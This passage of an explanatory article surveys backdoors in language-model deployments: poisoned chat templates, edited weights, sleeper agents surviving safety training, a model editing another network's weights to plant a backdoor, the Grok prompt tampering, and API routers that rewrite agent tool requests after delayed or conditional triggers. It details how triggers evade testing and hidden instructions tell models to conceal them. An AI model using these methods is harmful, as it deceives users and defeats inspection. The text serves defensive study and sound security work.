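θ<sub>p</sub> = the θ that minimises [mean *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*) over the clean set] + [mean *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*) over the poisoned set]

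Training lowers this sum by adjusting the weights in many small steps. If the attacker left out the clean set, the model could reach a low loss by answering everything in French. With the clean set included, French answers about rice raise the first mean, so the model has to learn to distinguish eggs from rice.

The objective doesn't state the trigger, so the model has to infer a rule from the examples, and that rule may be broader than the attacker intended. A model trained on these two sets might answer questions about omelettes, or about breakfast in general, in French. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in the backdoored models it tested. An attacker can narrow the rule by adding near misses to the clean set, such as questions about omelettes answered in English.

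Backdoors in neural networks go back to at least 2013, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which credits Geigel with the first. The later attack closest to a poisoned template is Virtual Prompt Injection. It fine-tunes a model to act as if the attacker's text were in the prompt whenever the trigger appears. With π for that text, as before, the attacker wants:

*f*<sub>θp</sub>(*t*(*x*)) ≈ *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*(*x* + π)), if *x* contains the trigger

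A template backdoor produces the right-hand side exactly, because it puts π in the prompt. Virtual Prompt Injection matches it only as well as the training worked, but π doesn't appear in the prompt. Its trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase, as *Lethe* (2025) explains.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and found that these could survive safety training, the further training that publishers use to remove unwanted behaviour. A publisher can therefore train a model to behave well on every prompt anyone thinks of and still leave the backdoor in place.

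*You Are the Trigger* mentions two attacks that don't rely on a single trigger phrase. In a 2026 attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, fine-tuning the model sets off the hidden behaviour. In the other, the trigger is several strings spread across a conversation.

### Editing a few weights

An attacker can also change selected weights directly, without a poisoned dataset. Two papers from November 2026 show how little this can require and how often it fails.

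Tanveer tried to make eighteen models produce a fixed marker word in response to a trigger. At each step, the method finds the row of weights that most affects the marker's probability and adjusts it slightly. With Microsoft's Phi-2, this took 300 steps and 332 seconds, and changed about 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion weights, or 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position. Eight prompts is a very small sample, and Tanveer doesn't claim that the two models behave identically on others.

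Phi-2 was the most favourable case. In the main runs, eight of the eighteen models produced the marker exactly, though Tanveer made only one attempt with most of them and didn't finish every run. A few others produced it with larger edits or a different trigger. The edit to Phi-4-mini worked but ruined the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900.

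Longer payloads were harder to train into a model, whereas a template only needs a longer sentence. In a comparison of ten models, six produced the short marker, but only three produced a complete request to use a tool. Phi-2 still couldn't produce one after 10,000 training steps.

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) had five language models edit the weights of a small network. Each model received the weights and a plain-English description of the backdoor to add, then returned new weights without running the network or seeing examples of its task.

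One of these networks was a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that sorted news articles into four topics. The backdoor was meant to make it label any article ending with the word "flag" as sport. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 of the network's weights, or 0.02%, and the edited network labelled all 1,710 triggered test articles as sport, up from 0.94% before the edit. None of these articles was about sport, so a network unaffected by the trigger would score close to zero, unlike in the BadTemplate tests. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%.

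The other four editors failed at this task, with success rates of at most 3.45%. All five succeeded on a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits, where Astra changed six weights. Wang, Lu and Li report only on the edited networks they had, so their figures don't show how often a new request would succeed.

For comparison, fine-tuning on poisoned examples produced a news backdoor that worked equally well, but the process changed 99.84% of the weights. An edit to only 0.02% of the weights is no better hidden from someone who has the original, because changing even one number changes the checksum.

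### What an examination of altered weights can find

An inspector who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see where they differ. In the edited Phi-2, the difference in one row was 226 standard deviations above the average row's, which makes the edit easy to spot.

The comparison shows that someone changed the weights, but not why. Tanveer also compared a model backdoored through poisoned training with one given similar but harmless fine-tuning. Both differed from the original in 196 groups of weights, and their largest deviations were almost the same, at 14.6 and 14.1. The detection rule flagged both. The comparison also doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor, because the original then contains it too.

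Without an original model to compare against, an inspector has to look for traces of the backdoor in the suspect model itself. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on models memorising some of their training examples. It samples text from the model, looks for strings that keep recurring and tests them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code.

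This depends on the poisoned examples appearing in the samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the subject, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

In Tanveer's own version of the test, 31 of 39 texts sampled from the model with poisoned training contained the phrase the attacker wanted it to produce, but none contained the trigger. An inspector would have learned that something was wrong, but not what sets it off. The test found neither the phrase nor the trigger in a model with directly edited weights, perhaps because it had no poisoned examples to memorise.

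Tanveer also built a scanner that combines several methods and tested it on 22 files, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of the five as backdoored, and labelled the fifth and all seventeen clean files as suspicious. Users can therefore learn almost nothing from a "suspicious" label. The four detections probably overstate the scanner's accuracy, because Tanveer had adjusted its rules using the same files.

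Research on the inner workings of backdoored models has gone further, but under easier conditions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor much like the cooking app's, in which a fixed sequence makes the model continue English text in French or German. The researchers knew the trigger, which an inspector normally wouldn't, and found patterns in the activations that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. These patterns were not always the ones that caused the change of language, so being able to detect the trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor.

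### The two kinds compared

The table sets a backdoor in the template or wrapper beside one in the weights.

| | Deployment layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to edit or distribute a text file | Influence over the training data, or the ability to alter the weight file |
| Cost | A few lines of code | Anything from a few minutes of editing to a full training run |
| Precision of the trigger | Exact, if ordinary code does the check | Learned, so similar words may also work |
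| Fine-tuning | Leaves the file unchanged | Sometimes removes the backdoor |
| Move to another system | Lost unless the template or code moves too | Goes with the weights |
| Removal | Replace the file | Replace the weights, or retrain and hope |
| What an inspector can read | The condition and the payload | Numbers |

A repackager who can replace the template in a GGUF file can usually alter its weights as well, so the same person could choose either attack. Changing the template takes less skill, works on the first attempt more often, and doesn't risk ruining the model.

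Fine-tuning doesn't change the template, but it may affect how well the model follows the payload. The effect of fine-tuning on a backdoor in the weights depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived further training, but a short round of fine-tuning almost completely removed the backdoor that activates when the model is compiled. In the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, fine-tuning activates the backdoor that the user may have hoped to remove.

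The two kinds of backdoor differ most clearly when the weights are moved to another system. If a company takes only the weights from a download and serves them with the publisher's template, it leaves the template backdoor behind without knowing it was there. A backdoor in the weights moves with them, although it may not work afterwards. When Tanveer rounded the weights of three successfully edited models to 8-bit precision, none still produced the exact marker. This was a simple rounding test, not a commonly used quantization method, and an attacker who expected quantization could prepare for it.

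Anyone with clean original files can remove either kind of backdoor by restoring them. The difference matters when no clean original exists, for instance because the suspect file is the only copy of a specialised model. An inspector can still read the template and delete the attacker's lines, but cannot read five thousand altered weights among billions in the same way. Retraining may remove a trained-in backdoor, but it is hard to be sure without knowing the trigger.

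Fogel and colleagues compare attacks on eight properties that an attacker would want. Their template backdoor has all eight, while training-time poisoning lacks three because it needs access to training, changes the weights and isn't cheap. The comparison is fair for poisoning but much less fair for direct editing, which needs no training data and took under six minutes with Phi-2.

The list also leaves out the properties on which a template does worse, such as hiding the payload from a reader and staying with the weights when they move to a new system. The table marks a malicious change to the system prompt as not persisting when the model reloads, which is doubtful because an app that keeps its system prompt in a settings file would load the altered version again.

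Reading the wrapper exposes the gate, whereas Tanveer's scanner couldn't clear any of seventeen clean models. This evidence supports nearly the reverse of what Arif and colleagues claim. They say a defender could detect data poisoning and backdoors in the weights offline, without running the system, but not their own attack on the wrapper and metadata.

Their paper also contradicts the entry, because it states that a digital signature covering the wrapper and metadata blocks the attack "by construction", and a defender needs only the files to check a signature. Arif and colleagues are right that the attack leaves no trace in the model's parameters, so their "no" would be correct for a defender who inspects only the weights.

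### How many test prompts would find the trigger?

Someone who can't read the backdoor can still try to set it off. Suppose the trigger occurs in a share *p* of the prompts a tester might send, and the tester picks *n* prompts at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts will contain it once on average. But some sets of 10,000 contain it two or three times, and others not at all. The chance of meeting it is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. To reach 95%, the tester needs about 30,000 prompts:

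*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

This calculation applies to both kinds of backdoor, but *p* may differ. A backdoor in the weights is easier to find if it also responds to phrases similar to the planted one. If those phrases together are nine times as common as the planted one, *p* rises to 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 prompts are enough.

An attacker can make *p* smaller by requiring several phrases at once. *Lethe* notes that such triggers sharply reduce accidental activation. If each phrase occurs independently in 1 in 100 prompts, two occur together in 1 in 10,000 and three in 1 in a million. With three phrases, a tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of activating the backdoor at least once.

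A tester who triggers the backdoor will find it only if the payload works and the tester notices it. In the template experiments, Llama-3.2-1B produced the attacker's visible web address in 39% of triggered cases. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 77,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the address at least once. A slightly wrong date would be even harder to notice.

Random test prompts may also differ from real users' messages, so a phrase that accountants type every day may rarely appear in a general test. Even a rare trigger can affect many people. In an app that receives a million messages a day, a trigger that appears in 1 of every 10,000 messages would activate the backdoor about 100 times a day.

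Reading the template avoids the calculation, because the condition is in the file however rarely users type the phrase. The work depends on the template's length, not on *p*. In the altered cooking template, a reader would find a line that checks for "egg" and another that adds "Answer in French." One prompt about eggs would then confirm the suspicion. The reader could still overlook ten lines among 250 or fail to recognise a disguised phrase, although even a disguised condition is code that somebody can question.

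A tester with a clean template could also render the same prompts with both templates and compare the resulting text. This still requires a prompt that contains the trigger, but it is much faster than running the model, and the added instruction appears in the text whether or not the model would have followed it.

### What an evaluation of the weights covers

Nobody can evaluate weights alone, because they do nothing until some program gives them a text. Every evaluation uses a template, *t*<sub>0</sub>, and some code to collect the answers, *g*<sub>0</sub>. The evaluator measures *g*<sub>0</sub>(*f*(*t*<sub>0</sub>(*x*))), but users of an altered deployment receive *g*′(*f*(*t*′(*x*))).

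The results carry over to any conversation in which the two deployments build the same prompt and process the text the same way. With a well-made backdoor, that means every conversation without the trigger. But the evaluation doesn't show whether there are exceptions or where they are. In Fogel and colleagues' test with factual questions, an evaluator who used the publisher's template would have reported the models' normal accuracy, without learning that it collapsed when the trigger appeared in a prompt built with the altered template.

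The template can change a model's measured safety even when nobody intends harm. Fogel and colleagues cite *ChatBug*, which showed that a model may comply with requests it would otherwise refuse if the deployer's format differs from the one the model learned. In their own tests, adding a safety instruction to both the template and the system prompt increased the average refusal rate for malicious requests by 12.5% without changing the weights. They tested only one model per family on one set of malicious requests.

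An evaluation of the weights can still measure how closely a model follows system instructions, including any that a template might add. To find out whether a template adds a hidden instruction, the evaluator has to examine the deployed system with its own template and code, and needs either a prompt that contains the trigger or permission to read the files.

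## Has this happened outside experiments?

People have altered the deployment layer of services that the public uses. In May 2025, a change to one system prompt affected a chatbot's replies across a large social network. In 2026, researchers tested 428 services that relay requests to models and found that nine rewrote the models' tool requests. Surveys of public files have also found chat templates with working backdoors, but these appear to be researchers' tests, and no survey has confirmed one released to harm users.

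### Surveys of public templates

Researchers uploaded some of the poisoned templates on Hugging Face. Rushit21's *llamafile-chat-template-poc* contains one made for a bug bounty, and Layerfault's *decoded-hidden-instruction* is a test file for scanners. Anyone who searches the site for malicious templates will find such files and has to separate them from real attacks.

The discovery of the flaw in llama-cpp-python prompted an early survey in May 2024. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) checked more than 116,000 GGUF models, about 46,000 of which contained a template. The templates were run in a sandbox and searched for suspicious strings. The search flagged about 70 models, but only one was dangerous, and it was a researcher's own exploit. The survey was designed to find templates that run commands on the user's computer, so a template that only adds "Answer in French."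 to questions about eggs would probably have passed.

In *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey from Splunk, Hodgkinson looked for templates that change what a model does. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from over 2,500 accounts. Many of these files are several gigabytes, so Hodgkinson's program requested only about the first 20 megabytes of each file it checked, enough to read the metadata.

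The program collected metadata from roughly 156,000 files. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and further grouping left about 50 templates for a person to inspect. Hodgkinson treated a template as concerning if it differed from the one displayed in the repository, particularly if it added instructions that the displayed version lacked. Some templates differed, but only in style or structure, usually because the repackager was targeting a different inference engine. The extra templates for tool use contained only instructions for formatting a request. Hodgkinson found nothing malicious and called template poisoning a plausible risk that nobody currently exploits.

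The survey may have missed poisoned files. The number of files is close to the number of models, which suggests that the program read only one file from each repository. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted about ten files per repository. If an attacker had poisoned only the 4-bit version of a model, the program could easily have read a clean file from the same repository instead.

The figure of 50 templates is also hard to reconcile with Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, which counts around 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month. Hodgkinson may have grouped similar templates, but the article doesn't give the rule for grouping them. That rule matters because a backdoor can be a few lines added to an otherwise familiar template.

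A larger survey accompanies c4nary, a scanner that analyses a template's code without running it. The survey is undated but probably later than Fogel and colleagues' count in April 2026, because it covers more repositories (192,032). The developer found 137,698 templates to analyse and applied the scanner's eight strictest template rules to them.

The rules flagged 28 repositories. In 24 of them, the template tried to run commands on the user's computer. The commands run only if the engine has a flaw like those in older versions of llama-cpp-python and in SGLang.

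The other four templates contained backdoors like the one that Fogel and colleagues built. One inserts a link into the conversation, along with instructions for the model to make the link look helpful and not to mention the instructions.

The developer classes all 28 as demonstrations, tests or research material. An earlier page about the Canary project called 24 templates "malicious". The later description seems more accurate, because a dangerous template doesn't prove that anyone meant to harm users. But that description relies at least partly on the repositories' names and contents, and an attacker could also put "test" in a name.

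The developer's own review found no false alarms among the 28, but that doesn't show how many backdoors the rules missed. The developer acknowledges that an attacker can evade the scanner by wording an instruction to avoid its keywords, so four is a minimum. This survey also used one representative file per repository.

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloadable file contains a different one. Hodgkinson's program and c4nary both read the GGUF files directly, so this trick wouldn't work on the files they checked. Neither survey covers models that companies share privately, files on other sites, or templates that somebody swaps after the scan. The surveys also count files or repositories instead of users, and one poisoned file in a popular repository could affect more people than hundreds of files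 that are rarely downloaded.

No source up to November 2026 confirms a malicious chat template in circulation. The latest source is a conference programme from OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, which lists a talk by Fogel and Omer Hofman for 6 November. They trained a scanner on a large collection of templates from a model hub, but their summary doesn't mention finding any attacks there.

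### The change to Grok's prompt

When a company hosts the model, one edit to the system prompt can reach every user at once, and users have no file to inspect. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics.

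xAI gave its explanation on Thursday. It said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts and that it had reversed the change.

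xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports. Anyone can now read the published prompts, but users still have to trust that xAI's servers use the same text. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

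This account comes from xAI, which didn't name the person responsible. The timing is consistent with it, because a company can change a prompt and reverse the change within hours, while retraining a model normally takes much longer. In the formula from the first section, someone replaced *t* and didn't change *f*. The person only needed a way past the company's review, not a poisoned file or access to anyone's computer.

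Unlike a hidden backdoor, the change had no trigger to keep it inactive during ordinary conversations, so people asking about baseball saw the result and news outlets reported it the same day. If the prompt had changed only the answers to one uncommon question, users might not have noticed for weeks.

xAI's statement doesn't explain why an instruction about one political topic affected answers about other subjects. Perhaps the instruction was meant to apply only when someone raised the topic, and the model applied it too widely, as Mistral-Small did with the rule in the BadTemplate tests.

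### Routers that rewrite tool requests

API routers pass an app's requests to one of several model providers. Developers use them to reach many models through one account, to pay less, or to get access in regions where a provider doesn't sell directly. Encryption protects the router's connections to the app and the provider, but the router decrypts every message and can alter it.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the method. The team opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on realistic tasks. They executed every returned tool request in a sandbox that recorded network connections, file changes and unusual programs. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious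 cases. The team counted a router as injecting code only if it changed a tool request to run a command, or install a software package, that an attacker controlled.

One paid router and eight free ones altered the model's tool requests. The requests remained in the correct format, so the agent program had no obvious reason to reject them. The routers made the changes after the model had finished writing, so the changes fall under altered post-generation code, *g*′.

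Two of the free routers also had triggers. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed tool requests only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking the user and the project was written in Rust or Go. These two routers are the closest confirmed cases outside experiments to a hidden backdoor in the deployment layer, because they were publicly available and behaved normally until their conditions were met.

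The earlier calculation of how many test prompts a tester needs would also fail for the first trigger, because it assumes each prompt has the same chance of activating the backdoor. Here the chance is zero for the first 50 requests, whatever they say, so a tester who sends only ten will always see a normal service. Liu and colleagues may also have missed other routers whose triggers their tasks never met.

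The study doesn't identify any customer who lost data or ran a harmful command, because the altered requests went to the researchers' own accounts. But it does show how exposed customers can be. The team set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Many of these users probably didn't know the decoys existed, because a customer chooses only the first router, which can pass requests to a second.

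Liu and colleagues also caught routers using login keys that the team had planted, but stealing a key doesn't change a model's answers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that in a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that companies use to run their own routers, attackers inserted code with access to every request and response in the affected systems. It doesn't report that the code altered any of them.

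### A second test of routers

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested twenty routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They retested almost all the router and model combinations 11 to 18 days later, and compared the results with the official services'. For one test, they asked for ordinary code and installation instructions, then searched 3,332 responses for lookalike package names, unexpected web addresses and hidden commands. Two of the researchers reviewed everything the search flagged and found no injected content.

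This result is compatible with the earlier one. If 9 in 428 routers inject code, the chance that a random sample of twenty contains none is:

(1 − 9/428)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.65

The two samples also came from different markets. Wu and colleagues chose routers with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, while most of those in the earlier study came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues sent only single requests and ran none of the returned commands, so they could have missed routers that act only when an agent is working without supervision.

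The researchers calculate that, at 95% confidence, at most 0.09% of responses contained content that their method would confirm as injected. This assumes the responses are independent, which they acknowledge may be wrong. A router that injects code will probably do it more than once, so 3,332 responses from twenty routers provide much less evidence than 3,332 unrelated responses would.

The other tests produced odd results that are harder to interpret. In the first round, four routers returned tool requests even though the team had switched tools off. One router accounted for 24 of the 30 requests, and all 30 named a dummy tool that the team had supplied but never meant the model to use. An attacker would gain little from that, so a fault in how the routers or the models handled the setting seems more likely. None of these requests appeared in the second round.

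Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same requests. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens and three of the routers counted about 4,400. A hidden system prompt would explain a fixed surplus like this, and would mean that the router had changed *t*. But the router produces the usage report itself and could have inflated the number. The team confirmed that one router charges customers for the extra tokens.

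A hidden prompt isn't necessarily malicious. The largest surplus came from a router that seems to add instructions for a coding assistant to every request. Such instructions could still worsen the answers or make the model refuse questions it would normally answer.

In the first round, nine of the twenty routers, including seven of the ten cheapest, also differed noticeably in accuracy from the official service. When asked for Claude Opus 5, one of them answered 70% of questions correctly, compared with 99% for the official service. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the router had added instructions, changed the settings or sent the questions to a cheaper model. The last of these would replace *f* itself. Another router matched the official service on GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell 25 percentage points behind it in the second, so a good result can become outdated within weeks.

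By the best available estimate, about 2% of the routers in one sample made malicious changes. The sample was mostly free services and left out the private and corporate routers that many companies use, so the figure isn't a reliable guide to routers in general. Nobody has a comparable figure for hosted models, because outsiders can't see the prompts.

Attackers may also have more reason to run a router than to poison a template. A router's operator sees each request, can choose which customers to attack, and can change the method at any time. Someone who uploads a poisoned template has to wait for people to download it and use the trigger phrase, and may never find out whether the attack worked.

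## What detects or prevents these changes?

Someone who downloads a model can read its template and code before running them. A customer of a hosted model or a router has no files to read, so most checks that work for downloads don't help them.

### The scans on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans every uploaded model for known malware, files that could run code while loading, and vulnerabilities in the binary data. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF files with poisoned templates and report that no scan flagged them. Before removing the files, they took a screenshot of the page for one, a backdoored Phi-4, showing a completed scan and no warning. Wang and colleagues found that the platform's checks also missed the tokenizers that carried BadTemplate.

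A template is plain text with ordinary loops and conditions, so the scanners correctly found no malware in it. They weren't designed to evaluate the instructions a template adds to a model's input. The test therefore shows a gap in the platform's checks, but it doesn't show that poisoned templates are hard to detect.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company replied that the problem was how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It said it planned no immediate changes but would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, answered on 20 June that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the team wrote its 2026 paper.

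### Comparing the template with the publisher's

Users can do the review that LM Studio expects of them if they have a trustworthy template to compare against. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and computes a hash of each. If the hashes differ, the tool prints the added or removed lines and returns an error code, so a company can set its build system to reject the file automatically.

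For the cooking app, the tool would print only the two lines of the egg backdoor, so the reader wouldn't have to find them in a long template.

The tool also gives a similarity score, which is easy to misread. Ten extra lines in a template of 250 lines would give a score of about 98% if all the lines were the same length:

2 × 250 / (250 + 260) ≈ 0.98

A high score means that the edit was small, and a backdoor can be a very small edit.

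Publishers often don't release their own GGUF file, so a deployer may have to take the reference template from the publisher's original repository. Comparing a template with the reference also can't distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate change. Companies edit templates to add their own system prompts or safety rules, and every such edit counts as a mismatch. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the false alarms make the method impractical at scale.

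That seems too pessimistic for a platform, because the study counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 repositories. Hugging Face could have someone review each distinct template once and apply the decision to every copy. If 1% of harmless templates looked suspicious, reviewers would have to examine about 31 templates instead of 1,800 repositories. A newly poisoned template would have a new hash, so it would go to the reviewers. Their workload would depend on how many new templates people upload each week, which the study doesn't report.

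An easier option for a single deployer who has the publisher's template is to load it in place of the bundled one, without working out why the two differ. This would discard any repairs the repackager had made, so it's worth reading the differences first.

### Scanning for suspicious logic

A scanner can look for backdoors without a reference template to compare against. Fogel and colleagues suggest searching for a combination of three features: a loop over the messages, a condition that compares the user's message with a particular string, and code after that condition that adds text to the system message. Legitimate templates may contain any one of these. The scanner would also look for suspicious wording in the added text, such as web addresses or instructions to conceal something.

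The team says that such a scanner would have flagged both of its poisoned files. This is weak evidence, since the same people wrote the attack and the rules. They also report no false-alarm rate. BadTemplate would escape a scanner that required all three features, because it adds its rule to every conversation unconditionally. An attacker who knows the scanner's rules can also write code that does the same thing without matching them.

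Elsewhere in the paper, Fogel and colleagues say that static analysis, which examines code without running it, cannot detect template backdoors because the harm comes from what the text means. This conflicts with their proposal for a scanner. Static analysis can often find where a template adds text and under what conditions. A person or another model then has to judge whether the text belongs there.

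Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of 40 poisoned templates, covering four models, five tasks and two kinds of trigger. They asked it about each template five times. It never flagged 35 of them, and it flagged each of the other five in one to four of the five attempts. Overall, it flagged a poisoned template in 15 of 200 attempts, or 7.5%. It flagged no clean templates.

GPT-4o's verdicts were also inconsistent. It flagged the word-trigger version of the news template four times out of five for Llama-3.1-8B but never for Llama-3.1-70B, although two sizes of the same model normally share a template. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o detected target labels such as "World" and "Health Care" because these words rarely appear in templates.

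The team's question may have been as much of a problem as the judge, GPT-4o. They asked whether the template contained harmful instructions, but a rule for labelling sentences that contain "cf" doesn't look harmful. A judge could instead list every instruction that might affect an answer, for a person to review. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

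### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets users check whether files have been changed without having a second copy. The signer hashes the files and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The user's software hashes the downloaded files and uses the matching public key, which anyone can have, to check the signature against the new hash. If anyone has changed even one character in the files after signing, the check fails.

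Sigstore, an open-source project, links signatures to an identity such as an email account and records them in a public log. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) applies the same idea to all the files in a model's folder.

A signature protects only the files it covers. Arif and colleagues distinguish signing the full bundle from partial signing, which might cover the weights but leave out the wrapper and metadata. Someone can then replace the wrapper without invalidating the signature on the weights.

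Full signing blocks the team's attack only if the attacker changes a package that somebody else has signed. In the team's threat model, the attacker is a developer who publishes the package and can sign it themselves.

Suppose Alice repackages the cooking app's model, adds the egg condition to the template and signs the whole file. A user's software correctly reports a valid signature, because the file came from Alice and nobody has changed it since, but questions about eggs still get French answers. Signing would have helped if the publisher had signed the original file and the user accepted only the publisher's signature.

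Requiring the publisher's signature on GGUF files is difficult because even an honest repackager changes the publisher's files during conversion, so the signature can't cover the result. Fogel and colleagues point to SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, and note that GGUF files come with no comparable record. A signed record could name the original files and the conversion tool. If a trusted service did the conversion and copied the publisher's template, users wouldn't have to trust individual repackagers.

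Schulz and colleagues recommend similar measures against altered computation graphs. They want publishers to hash or sign the full graph as well as the weights, and they want the community to maintain a public registry of hashes for verified models. Companies would also compare graphs automatically each time they redeploy a model. The ShadowLogic edit adds constants and operations, so a comparison with the original graph should reveal it even if the attacker has disguised their purpose. Schulz and colleagues report no tests of these defences.

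Legitimate changes also make detection harder, because software that speeds up a model rewrites its graph. Schulz and colleagues cite a study by Louloudakis and Rajan that tested the standard ONNX optimiser on more than 500 models. About 9% of the optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. A deployer can avoid some of the confusion by checking the publisher's graph before optimising it. Schulz and colleagues hope that future tools will be able to prove that two graphs compute the same function.

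### Filters before and after the template

Fogel and colleagues call the payload "architecturally unreachable" by input-level defences, such as filters that check messages for prompt injection. If *q* is a filter that an application runs on the conversation before passing it to the engine, the model receives:

*t*′(*q*(*x*))

The template *t*′ adds the payload after *q* finishes, as it did in the spotlighting test, so the claim is correct for any filter in this position.

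Such a filter can still disable the backdoor by changing the trigger. If it rephrases "please answer precisely" as "give an exact answer", a template that searches for the original phrase adds nothing to the prompt. However, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *STAR* that defences that rewrite messages can distort harmless requests.

A check that runs after the template can look for a payload by removing the role markers and the app's own messages from the rendered prompt. The template added any text that remains. If it had added "Answer in French." to a question about eggs, the check would find that sentence, and the software could block the request before the model receives it.

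Ordinary templates also add text to the prompt, such as the date or instructions for formatting tool requests. A deployer could approve these additions once and have the software report anything new. The check should also confirm that the prompt still contains all the original messages, because a template could remove a safety rule from the system message instead of adding text.

This approach doesn't depend on finding the trigger in advance. In the earlier calculation, a tester needed about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in 1 of 10,000. A check on every rendered prompt can detect the change when a user types the trigger phrase, but it has to run on every request. Logging whole prompts would store everything users write, so it would be better to record only the unexpected text.

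Fogel and colleagues discuss three countermeasures: sandboxing, comparison with the publisher's template, and pattern scanning. None of these checks the rendered prompt, so they report no detection rate for such a check. Comparing strings should be enough to find added text reliably, but deciding whether an unfamiliar addition is harmful could still be difficult.

### Watching the model's probabilities

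STAR, the method of Park and colleagues, looks for signs of a hidden instruction in the model's reasoning. It compares two probabilities for each token the model has written. *Q* is the token's probability given the full prompt and the reasoning so far, and *P* is its probability given only the reasoning. The score for the token is:

*s* = ln *Q* − ln *P*

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.003 without it, the score is ln(200), or about 5.3. A high score means that the prompt made an otherwise unlikely step much more likely. A single high score could be harmless, so STAR keeps a running total:

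*total* = max(0, *previous total* + *s* − *k*)

STAR subtracts the constant *k* from the total at each step, so the total grows only if scores stay high. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Park and colleagues tested STAR on three attacks, one of which puts its rule in the system instructions. On Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, STAR's AUROC was at least 0.98 on all five question sets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked answer scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The check took less than half a second.

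A usable detector also needs a good threshold. For the attack through system instructions on Qwen3-8B, the F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was only 0.61 to 0.75. The AUROC was almost 1 in the same tests, so a different threshold must have existed that would have separated attacks from non-attacks well.

BadTemplate closely resembles the attack through system instructions by Zhang and colleagues, so STAR might detect BadTemplate in a model that reasons before answering. If the model wrote only a label, as in the classification tests, STAR would have little to score, because it adds up scores over many tokens and skips the earliest ones. A deployer's own unusual instructions could also raise the total, since STAR measures how strongly the prompt steers the model, whoever wrote it.

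### Comparing the model's text with what the user receives

Changes made after generation don't affect the prompt or the model's probabilities. To find them, a deployer can record the text as it leaves the engine and compare it with the text that reaches the user. In the cooking app, the line "Recipe help from the Kitchen App" would appear only in the text that reaches the user. The recording has to happen outside the wrapper, because an altered wrapper could write a false record.

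Ordinary wrappers also remove end markers and add notices, so the deployer needs a list of permitted changes. In an agent, the same comparison should cover tool requests, to check that the command the program runs matches the one the model wrote.

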